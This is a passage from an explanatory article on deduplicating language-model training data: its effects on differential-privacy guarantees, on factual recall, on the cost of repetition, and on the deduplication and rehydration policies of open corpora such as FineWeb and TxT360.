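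| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times | at most 73% |
| 40 | 4 | 55 times | at most 98% |

These are upper limits, so a real attacker might learn much less. But with 40 copies, the guarantee no longer rules out much. Deduplicating the pages down to one would restore the original limit, which is why Kandpal and colleagues consider deduplication necessary even with differential privacy.

### Copies in a model trained with differential privacy

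Google pretrained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, entirely with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a tiny allowance, δ (delta), of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ added to the right-hand side of the definition. The calculation already accounts for training on the same sequence over multiple epochs, but duplicate copies within the dataset weaken the guarantee.

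Google deliberately repeated some documents in the dataset by sampling its better sources more often, up to seven times per document but usually fewer than three. Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate records. For a phone number in a document sampled seven times, the guarantee is therefore no better than ε = 14, which allows an outcome to become 1.2 million times as likely.

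The extra allowance grows as well. By the derivation in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022), k copies multiply δ by

$$1 + e^{\varepsilon} + e^{2\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}$$

Seven copies at ε = 2 multiply δ by about 188,000, raising it to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Sinha and colleagues still detected no memorization in their million samples, even when they counted near-exact matches, so the model may protect repeated text much better than its guarantee requires.

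This protection has drawbacks. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. The two models differ in other ways, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also links differentially private training to more fabrication.

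Deduplication can break the privacy guarantee if developers leave it out of the calculation. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with images. An attacker adds many images to the dataset that each closely resemble one target image but not each other. If the target is in the dataset, the deduplication software links them all into one cluster and deletes most or all of them; otherwise, it keeps them all. One record can therefore affect whether hundreds of others stay in the dataset, and the attacker can find out whether the target was there by testing for the added images, which are easier to detect.

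In one test by Debenedetti and colleagues, a system with a calculated ε of 1 had a true ε of at least 7.5. They conclude that the privacy guarantee has to cover deduplication and training together. The attack requires someone to plant data before training, which is possible when the corpus is collected from the open web.

Even a correctly calculated privacy guarantee applies to records rather than people. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* argues that the boundaries of one person's private information are very hard to identify in ordinary language. If the phone number's owner posted it once and two friends repeated it in their own words, deduplication based on wording would keep all three pages. The guarantee for the number would then weaken to 3ε at best, although each page would still have a guarantee of ε.

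## How often a fact must appear before a model can recall it

Models recall a fact better the more often their training data states it, but no fixed number of exposures is enough for every fact. The number needed depends on the model's size, the time between exposures, and whether the wording varies. The effect of varied wording matters most for deduplication, because it bears on whether identical copies help a model learn the facts they contain.

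### Reciting a biography without knowing the person

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models* that a model can recite a text but fail to recall most of its facts when questioned. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on one six-sentence biography per person, trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked about the other half. The models had memorized the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of these questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name, but got only 33% of those right. A larger model also failed after 1,350 exposures to each biography.

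Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order. It rose to 70% when the five biographies had the same six sentences in different orders, compared with 41% when they had different wording in a fixed order.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each person's details from the model's internal activations. With one biography per person, the classifier could hardly predict the employer until the model reached the words just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences, so a question that gave only the person's name seldom produced the answer. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier could predict nearly every detail as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

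Identical copies may be more useful in a real corpus than in this experiment. When Allen-Zhu and Li added questions about half of the people to the pretraining data, models trained on one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. Including several varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. Web text contains many questions and many people described in different ways, so a model trained on it may learn how to retrieve facts that it has seen in only one wording.

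### Long-tail knowledge

Most facts on the web appear rarely, and researchers call them long-tail knowledge. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how well models recall them. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did this for thousands of quiz questions and compared the counts with the models' answers.

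The largest model in the open BLOOM family, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around 10 relevant documents in its training data and over 55% of those with around 10,000. The gap was not simply due to rare questions being harder, because people given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

Counts of relevant documents are a rough measure of how often a model has seen a fact. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 relevant documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of that information. Ten relevant documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact. The counts also include copies, so a wire story on 40 sites would count as much as 40 separate accounts.

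To test whether the documents caused the better answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then chose 100 questions from each range of counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but only slightly worse on those with few, which the first model had mostly failed too. This is good evidence that the documents matter, but it doesn't show how many a model needs, because the experiment removed all of them at once.

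Results from newer models suggest that Kandpal and colleagues were far too pessimistic when they extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the preceding text of the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts.

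Recall was much worse. To count as recalling a fact, a model had to answer four questions about it reliably, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. Without time to reason, the same models failed this test for a quarter to a third of the facts. The gap between well-known and obscure facts was also mainly one of recall:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
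|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Reasoning before answering narrowed the recall gap from 21 to 12.5 percentage points, but smaller models still had not stored many of the facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Rewording the questions made no significant difference, which seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's result. But the models that failed in their study had seen each fact in only one wording, while facts from Wikipedia usually appear in other wordings elsewhere. Wikipedia is also an easy case because developers tend to favor it in training data, so a model may see even a little-read article many times. The botanist's birth date, which appears on six obscure pages, could be much rarer than any fact in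 this test. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that failures on rare facts persist even in larger models.

### Bringing out facts that a model has stored

Further training can also help models state facts they have stored. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for correct answers to factual questions, without letting them reason first. They removed any test question about a fact that appeared in this training.

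Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to the starting level. On the Natural Questions test, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46%. The training had not covered the tested facts, so the models must have learned them earlier, or at least learned enough to guess them.

Yang and colleagues then looked at questions that the models had answered wrongly before reinforcement learning. They had sampled 128 answers to each question from the original models. After training, the models answered correctly 6–13% of the time if none of those samples were correct, about 52% if 9 to 16 were, and about 84% if at least 65 were. The original models could usually give the same correct answers within 256 attempts, so reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already give. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, especially where few answers are plausible.

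The most useful training questions were those that a model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone gave about 83% of the improvement from training on all the data. The model still occasionally answered them correctly during training, and the algorithm reinforced those answers.

Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve scores on SimpleQA, a test of difficult facts on which the models had scored only 4–5%. Developers therefore can't rely on it to replace missing exposures. But a wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact appeared too rarely for the model to store it, so the number of exposures needed for recall also depends on what developers do after pretraining.

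### Ten copies, ten paraphrases or one exposure

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, compared exact repeats with paraphrases during ordinary pretraining. They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by a prime minister called Zorgon. They then resumed training partly trained versions of the open model OLMo on the usual data, with the descriptions added. They included 40 descriptions ten times in identical words, 40 in ten different wordings, and 40 only once. Repeats came 100 training steps (about 420 million tokens) apart. Training then continued for another 1,500 steps without the descriptions.

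Chang and colleagues tested each description with 15 unfinished sentences. Five came straight from the description, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine information from several sentences. For each one, they measured the log-probability the model assigned to the correct ending.

Each exposure raised this log-probability, which then fell until the next exposure. Over ten exposures, the gains built up. Ten identical copies gave larger gains than ten paraphrases on all three kinds of sentence, including the paraphrased ones. But the gains from copies faded faster, and the two groups ended at a similar level.

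The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure to a fact than the 1-billion-parameter one. However, a model that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer training improves recall mainly because facts recur more often, while the effect of each exposure stays about the same.

This experiment is the closest thing to a controlled test of how deduplication affects factual recall, but Chang and colleagues measured only log-probabilities. They didn't ask the models any questions, so a higher log-probability may not mean that a model would answer more questions correctly.

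### Forgetting between exposures

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the peak gain remained t steps after the peak that followed the last exposure. If ℓ is the log-probability of the correct ending, the remaining share is

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

This share fell along a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of t:

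$$R(t_2) = R(t_1) - a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

With a = 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its peak gain each time the number of steps, t, grows tenfold. It loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting slows over time.

Extending the line gives the point where nothing of the gain remains. These are the results for paraphrased sentences in the 7-billion-parameter model:

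| Tokens seen before the experiment | a, copies | a, paraphrases | Gain gone after, copies | Gain gone after, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion | 0.24 | 0.20 | 72 billion tokens | 275 billion tokens |
| 500 billion | 0.25 | 0.23 | 95 billion tokens | 87 billion tokens |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.21 | 0.21 | 214 billion tokens | 295 billion tokens |

Chang and colleagues infer that there is a learnability threshold, a maximum interval between exposures to a fact. If the interval is longer, the model loses everything it gained from one exposure before the next, and never learns the fact however long it trains. If the threshold were 95 billion tokens and the corpus had 10 trillion, a fact would need about 105 evenly spaced exposures per epoch. The wire story's 40 copies would be 250 billion tokens apart, too far apart for the model to learn the fact, so deleting 39 of them would make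 no difference.

That conclusion is more precise than the evidence allows. The experiment followed forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens, so the threshold is extrapolated to more than ten times that distance. Chang and colleagues call the pattern a power law, but a true power law, in which R is proportional to t raised to a negative power, never reaches zero. If forgetting follows a true power law over longer distances, some of the gain always remains and there is no strict threshold. The estimate also depends heavily on training conditions. When the researchers cut the text per training step by a factor of 16, the estimate for copies in the middle row fell from 95 billion tokens to about 3 billion.

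It is also unclear whether models forget copies faster than paraphrases. Chang and colleagues cite faster forgetting as a reason deduplication helps, but the difference was small and disappeared in the last row. In the 1-billion-parameter model, after about 500 billion tokens, the result reversed (a = 0.22 for copies and 0.26 for paraphrases). With less text per step, the larger model also forgot paraphrases slightly faster. Their results are much stronger evidence that models forget facts between exposures than that they forget copies faster than paraphrases.

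### How much factual knowledge fits in a model

A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used invented biographies to measure how many facts a model can hold. It counted only the bits needed for the facts, not the surrounding words. The facts about each person, excluding the name, took about 47.6 bits.

Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports a similar maximum of about 2.2 bits per parameter in very small models. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold the details of about 42 million invented people, excluding their names. These exposure counts relate to how fully a model uses its capacity, and a model with room to spare may need fewer exposures to learn a single fact.

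Models stored slightly more information when each exposure to a biography had new wording than when the same text recurred 1,000 times, apparently because they didn't have to memorize a particular arrangement of sentences. Facts that appeared in only one wording took up about as much capacity, but the models could hardly use any of them to answer questions.

Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk text, and trained for eight times as long so that each useful fact still got 100 exposures. When the junk described 100 million other people, too many for the model to learn about, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With 300 exposures, capacity was still a third of the level without junk. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, capacity for the useful facts didn't fall.

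Adding a marker to the start of every useful biography reduced the first loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a website's name at the top of its pages, which could help a model recognize sources rich in facts. Software that deletes repeated strings might remove these names when they are part of a long page header.

### Does deduplication leave more room for other facts?

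Supporters of deduplication argue that it helps a model learn more, because removing repeated documents leaves more training and capacity for other facts. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on preparing web text, states that repeated documents "add no new knowledge" and waste tokens.

The point about training is simple arithmetic. With a fixed number of training tokens, every copy of the wire story takes the place of some other text. Whether recall improves depends on what developers do with the tokens they save. Suppose deduplication halves the corpus. The developers could fill the gap with new pages or train on the remaining ones twice:

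| Training data | Exposures to the wire story's facts | Exposures to the botanist's birth date |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus, one epoch | 40 | 6 |
| Matching text removed, new pages added | 1 | 6 |
| Matching text removed, second epoch | 2 | 12 |
| Pages with similar meaning merged, one epoch | 1 | 1 |

The second epoch doubles the exposures to the botanist's birth date, but in the same six wordings. New pages help the model recall the date only if they mention her. If they are full of unrelated details, they could make recall worse, as varied junk data did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

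The claim that deduplication frees capacity for facts is weaker. A passage takes up about the same capacity however often it occurs, and the repetitive junk didn't reduce the models' capacity for useful facts. But that junk contained only about 48,000 bits of personal details, too few to fill much of a model's capacity. A web corpus contains many more repeated passages, and a model that memorizes them word for word has less capacity for facts. Cutting a repeated passage, such as a menu, from a thousand copies to one may free capacity if the model then doesn't memorize it.

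Deduplication also makes the frequencies of facts more even, which may help a model that has more facts to learn than it can hold. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show that such a model recalls fewer facts than its capacity allows, and that uneven frequencies make this worse. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites theoretical work explaining why a model with limited capacity tends to use it on frequent facts first. In a talk on *Cram Less to Fit More*, Talwar proposed selecting data with fewer facts and more even frequencies. Deduplication evens out the frequencies, but the number of facts grows if developers then add new pages. Morris and colleagues found that a model at capacity memorizes less of each text as the data grows.

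Showing a model every fact equally often isn't always best. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on invented biographies and found that it went through a long plateau before it learned anything about individuals. The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Showing some people more often shortened it, apparently because the model sooner developed a general mechanism for recalling facts, but slowed learning about everyone else. When training was short or the population large, the model learned more overall from an uneven mix. Removing every repetition could therefore delay recall in some models, though even a deduplicated web corpus will mention famous people much more often than obscure ones.

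### Does deduplication remove exposures that a fact needs?

One argument against deduplication is that models need repeated copies to learn some facts. There is good evidence that models recall a fact better after seeing it more often, but it is less certain that repeating the same text has this effect. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could hardly answer questions after 1,350 exposures to a single wording, while in Chang and colleagues' experiment, ten copies ended up about as useful as ten paraphrases.

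Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Chang and colleagues' models had already trained on at least 168 billion tokens of varied text, so they had probably learned how to recall facts, while the failing models in the other experiment had trained only on one biography per person. The tests also differed, since an unfinished sentence about the government of Mars helps a model much more than a question that contains only a person's name. Copies of the wire story would therefore probably strengthen a model's memory of the story's facts, but ten copies may still help less than ten different accounts when someone asks a short question.

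Deduplication does the most harm to facts that a model would recall with every copy in the training data but not with fewer. If a fact has thousands of exposures, removing half of them affects recall little. Users also wouldn't notice the loss of copies of a fact that the model would have missed anyway. Larger models probably need fewer exposures, so the affected facts will differ from model to model.

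How much deduplicating the wire story affects recall depends on what else the corpus contains. If the story covers an election, other reporters, later articles and encyclopedias will state the same facts in different words, so removing 39 of its 40 copies has little effect. If it is the only report to name the new head of a small-town library, the model sees that name repeatedly only because of the copies, and cutting them to one could easily prevent the model from learning it.

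For the botanist, only merging pages by meaning could directly reduce recall. It would cut the number of exposures and remove the variety that made facts easier to extract in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. A small model would probably fail to recall her birth date even from all six pages, so the loss would matter more for a large model that could have learned it.

### Few direct comparisons

Researchers have rarely compared factual recall in models trained on original and deduplicated versions of the same corpus. Lee and colleagues compared such models on copying, efficiency and perplexity, but not on answers to factual questions. The Pythia suite includes matching pairs of such models that would suit a recall test, but Biderman and colleagues compared them on verbatim memorization. Dataset builders report benchmark scores for models trained on deduplicated corpora, but these scores usually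 combine recall with other abilities.

*How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) comes closer, because it used the same number of training tokens for the original and deduplicated corpora. The original was machine-written medical text, 79% of it redundant. The model trained on the deduplicated version was better at finding disease names in a text, by 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. For rare diseases, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Finding a name in a supplied text is also a different task from recalling a fact from memory.

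Researchers could test this directly by training two models on the same number of tokens, one from the original corpus and one from the deduplicated corpus. They would then ask both models about facts grouped by how many copies and how many independent statements each fact had in the original. If copies matter for recall, the model trained on deduplicated text should do worse on facts with many copies of a single statement. If the training freed by removing duplicates matters more, that model should do better on facts like the botanist's birth date.

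## How much repetition dataset builders keep, and what it costs

Almost all developers train models on text that contains some repetition. Some duplicates survive deduplication, many developers train for more than one epoch, and some deliberately repeat documents they consider good. A few extra epochs usually do little harm, but repeating a small set of documents a hundred times can waste as much as a third of the computation, at least in small models.

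### A small set of documents repeated many times

In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues trained models on data in which a small fraction of the text was repeated. The models got worse at predicting held-out text, and the damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. The researchers expressed this damage as a loss of model size, because a model trained with repeats did only as well as a smaller model trained without them. But every model received the same number of tokens, so the larger ones had too little text for their size and the smaller ones had far more than usual.

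*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* describes a newer version of this experiment, using models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Larger models got more text, and the runs ranged from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. The figures below for individual models are for 20, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computation. In each run with repeats, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10% came from a smaller pool in which every document appeared R times. That 10% share was fixed, so more repeats meant a smaller pool. For the largest model, the share was 688 million tokens, which could be 69 million tokens appearing ten times or 688,000 tokens appearing a thousand times.

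The largest model did worst when a pool of 4.5 million tokens was repeated about 155 times, and the smallest when 50,000 tokens were repeated about 1,400 times. Across all the settings, the worst repeat count raised the loss on held-out text by 1.0% to 4.2%.

These percentages sound small, but at this stage of training it takes a lot of computation to lower the loss by a few percent. The researchers therefore converted loss into computation. They trained six models without repeats and fitted a curve to their losses, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

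$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 \times 10^{5}\, C^{-0.317}$$

On this curve, a 344-million-parameter model trained without repeats should reach a loss of about 2.93. With the worst number of repeats, the loss was about 3.01, which should take only 67% of the computation to reach without repeats. The repeats therefore had the same effect as cutting the computation by 33%. For the smallest model, the equivalent cut was 19%.

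Repeats made up 10% of the tokens. If the model had learned nothing from them, the run would have wasted only about a tenth of its computation, so the repeats must also have made the model worse at predicting other text.

The researchers found the same pattern in linear regression, which suggests that it doesn't depend on how language models are built. Their regression predicts a number that depends on several inputs, but it uses only some of them, so every example contains an error from the missing inputs. Across r different examples, these errors partly cancel, and the variance of their sum is r times that of a single error. Across r copies of one example, the errors are identical, so the variance of their sum is r² times that of a single error. The regression then fits a coincidence in the repeated examples as if it were a general rule. This does little harm when each example has only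 a few copies. It also does less harm when the repeated pool is tiny, because fitting a handful of examples hardly changes the other predictions. The harm is greatest when the pool has a lot of influence but is too large to fit without noticeably changing the other predictions.

It's unclear how far these numbers apply to large models. Within the range tested, doubling the model size roughly halved the most damaging number of repeats. Extending that trend to 7 billion parameters gives about eight repeats, but extending it to 70 billion gives fewer than one, which is impossible. The researchers interpret the trend as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows faster than computation, although in their fit the most damaging pool grows slightly more slowly than computation (an exponent of 0.93). They trained only one model per setting, on a single corpus, and always with 10% repeats. They consider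 the finding that damage peaks at moderate repeat counts more reliable than the exact percentages.

Held-out loss is also a poor measure of verbatim memorization. A tiny pool of data repeated thousands of times may harm a model's general predictions less than a larger pool repeated 155 times, but the model is probably more likely to reproduce the tiny pool verbatim.

### The whole corpus repeated for a few epochs

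Repeating everything a few times is much less harmful. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four epochs is almost as useful as training on the same amount of new text. After that, each epoch adds less. They described this with a formula for the amount of new text that a repeated corpus is worth, where U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of epochs after the first:

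$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left(1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right)$$

The constant R* determines how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* were 15, four epochs would be worth 3.7 epochs of new text, and no number of epochs could be worth more than 16.

In this formula, another epoch can be useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, and found that the loss eventually rises. They added a penalty for repetition:

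$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The first three terms are the loss that no model can avoid, the loss added by having too few parameters (N), and the loss added by training on too few tokens, with repeats counted as if they were new. The last term is the repetition penalty, which grows with every extra epoch and with the number of parameters per unique token. On the same data, an extra epoch therefore adds ten times as much penalty for a model with ten times the parameters. A more flexible version of the formula fits the results better, and in it each epoch adds more to the penalty than the one before.

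To test the formulas, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each one recommended for the same amount of computation. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens and the larger of two compute budgets:

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats count as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

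Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended training a smaller model for more epochs when text is scarce. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to a curve that the earlier study had borrowed from another team's experiments. That curve explained only 71% of the variation among the study's own single-epoch runs, compared with 99% after refitting. With the refitted curve, the two analyses agree.

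Developers can also make repetition less harmful by increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights toward zero during training and makes it less likely to fit individual texts too closely. Raising weight decay to ten times the usual value cut the penalty P by about 70%, but it somewhat increased the loss when the model trained for only one epoch.

A better corpus can be worth repeating even when plenty of other text is available. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared a large web corpus with DCLM-baseline, which keeps the best-scoring tenth of it. Ten epochs of DCLM-baseline gave better average scores on 22 tasks than one epoch of the larger corpus, provided that they increased weight decay. Repeated text still gave lower scores than fresh text of the same quality. For a 12.6-billion-parameter model, the average score was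 0.550 after one epoch of DCLM-baseline text and 0.523 after ten epochs of a tenth as much text. Without the extra weight decay, the ten-epoch score was 0.489.

### Deduplicating each crawl separately

Removing more duplicates doesn't always produce a better corpus. When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, they first used MinHash to remove near-duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backward, deleting any page that resembled one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left about 4 trillion tokens in total. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens did only slightly better than one trained on the text before deduplication.

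To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from late 2013. Deduplication had kept about 31 billion tokens and deleted about 460 billion. They deduplicated the deleted text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens. They then trained one model on this text and another on the text that had originally been kept, and the first model did better. When they inspected the kept text, they found that it contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

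The likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online. A useful article from 2013 may still be there in 2023, so the procedure keeps the newer copy and deletes the older one. A spam page that disappeared within months has no later copy, so the procedure keeps it. If the article appears in 50 snapshots and the spam page in one, the article starts with 50 times the spam page's weight. Deduplicating across all snapshots gives them equal weight.

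Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better scores. They also tried four lighter ways to remove the remaining duplicates between snapshots, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line, but all four made the scores worse. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that deleting copies from clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

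Each test model trained on 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, or less than 2%, so a page with 50 copies would appear in its sample about once on average. The copies mostly affected which pages the model trained on, so this result doesn't show that models benefit from reading the same page many times.

Fang and colleagues separated these two effects by training 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens chosen in different ways from DCLM-baseline, a 3.8-trillion-token corpus that still contains many duplicates. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions on academic and professional subjects, so guessing gives about 25%.

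| How they chose the text | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Keep one copy of everything, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random from the full corpus | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |

Training on whole groups of copies gave the worst results, so repetition itself was harmful. But the model did well when trained on one copy of each heavily duplicated document, even though this meant discarding over 96% of the corpus. The number of copies is therefore a useful sign of quality in this corpus, DCLM-baseline. It had already passed a strict quality filter, which may have removed much of the boilerplate common among heavily duplicated pages elsewhere.

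The large difference on MMLU may be specific to models of this size. With a deduplicated version of DCLM-baseline from the AI company Zyphra, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 42.2 to 29.4, but a 12-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 58.3 to 56.8. The smaller model had perhaps only just begun to do better than guessing, and at that stage a modest change in training text could change scores a lot.

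### Repeating documents on purpose

If the number of copies is a sign of quality, developers can remove the copies, record how many there were, and use the counts to decide what to repeat. Penedo and colleagues call this rehydration. For FineWeb2, they first removed near-duplicates across all snapshots of each language.

To set the weights, they calculated the share of documents at each cluster size that their quality filters rejected. The size with the lowest rejection rate got a weight of 10, so its documents appear ten times in the final corpus. Every size with a rejection rate above the average for the language got a weight of 1, and the sizes in between got intermediate weights. Suppose the filters rejected 50% of documents overall and 30% at the best cluster size. With linear interpolation, a size with a rejection rate of 40% would get a weight of 5.5.

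In French, the filters rejected the most documents among pages with no copies and pages with the most copies. Most of the other languages checked had a similar pattern, though the best cluster size depended on the size of the corpus. Rehydration generally improved benchmark scores across nine test languages, including some where deduplication alone had helped little.

Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *TxT360*, had earlier proposed repeating documents based on how many copies each had. Their corpus covers 99 Common Crawl snapshots and 14 other sources. Deduplication left about 5 trillion tokens, and the suggested repetition expands these to more than 15 trillion. *LLM360 K2* (2025) explains that people repost well-regarded articles, so these already appear more often on the web. It also notes that templates can appear millions of times for reasons that have little to do with how well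 regarded they are.

The TxT360 weights rise with the number of copies. The developers of *K2-V2*, a 70-billion-parameter model, used these weights for its training data. They say they chose the values heuristically, with some help from small experiments. The last column gives the total share of the training mix that came from TxT360 web pages, including versions with added questions and answers.

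| Copies found | Weight | Share of K2-V2's training mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23.8% |
| 2–5 | 3 | 25.1% |
| 6–10 | 5 | 10.4% |
| 11–100 | 5 | 13.5% |
| 101–1,000 | 8 | 0.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 10 | 0.009% |

Penedo and colleagues object that these weights use fixed ranges, which don't suit corpora of different sizes because a smaller corpus has smaller clusters. They also object that the weights favor the most duplicated documents, which they found to be generally of lower quality. Zyphra's findings support this second objection. Like K2-V2's developers, Zyphra found mostly boilerplate in large clusters, such as repeated advertisements and licence agreements.

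The second objection is right in principle but makes little difference to K2-V2. Documents with more than 1,000 copies make up less than 0.01% of its training mix, even with a weight of 10. The weights for documents with 2 to 100 copies matter far more, because those documents make up about half of the mix.

A more direct approach is to repeat documents according to a quality score. Fang and colleagues tried this with the full DCLM-baseline corpus and with a much smaller pool, and their results suggest that repeating good text helps mainly when it is scarce. With the full corpus, the best strategy was to take one copy of each top-scoring document, which gave 46.0 on MMLU, compared with 38.5 for four copies of a smaller selection. With the smaller pool, the best strategy was to repeat good documents up to five times and include fewer copies of weaker ones.

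### What builders of open corpora do now

Recent open corpora differ in where their builders look for duplicates and in how much repetition they add back:

| Corpus | Where the builders removed near-duplicates | Repetition that remains or returns |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Within each snapshot | Copies from different snapshots |
| DCLM-baseline | Within each of ten parts | Copies from different parts |
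| FineWeb2 | Across all snapshots of a language | Up to 10 times, by rejection rate |
| TxT360 | Across all snapshots and other sources | Up to 10 times, by number of copies |
| Fine PT-PT Web | Within each collection, then across all of them | Optional weights by number of copies, with a cap |

The last of these is a corpus of European Portuguese. Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, give larger clusters higher weights but cap the weights of very large ones, which usually contain spam or boilerplate. This avoids part of the problem with TxT360's weights. The developers of Olmo 3 also repeated selected high-quality text.

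A corpus can still consist mostly of duplicates after deduplication. Fang and colleagues found that 33% of the documents in a small version of DCLM-baseline were near-duplicates. In a version made from 20 times as much raw data, the figure was 83%, because a larger crawl contains more copies of the same pages.

These policies can change how often a model encounters a fact. Suppose Common Crawl saved every page from the earlier examples in ten snapshots. In one epoch over the whole corpus, the model would have these exposure counts:

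| Policy | Wire story's facts | Botanist's birth date | Private phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 400 | 60 | 10 |
| Deduplicate within each snapshot | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Deduplicate across all snapshots | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Deduplicate across all snapshots, then apply TxT360's weights | 8 | 30 | 5 |

The botanist's six pages are independent of one another, but each also appears in other snapshots, so deduplicating across snapshots can cut her exposures by a factor of ten, even with software that compares only wording. Deduplicating within each snapshot favors her pages over the wire story, because it removes the story's syndicated copies and keeps the repeated crawls of her pages. It also keeps all ten copies of the phone number. The choice between the two methods could determine whether a small model recalls her birth date, although the extra copies add no new wording.

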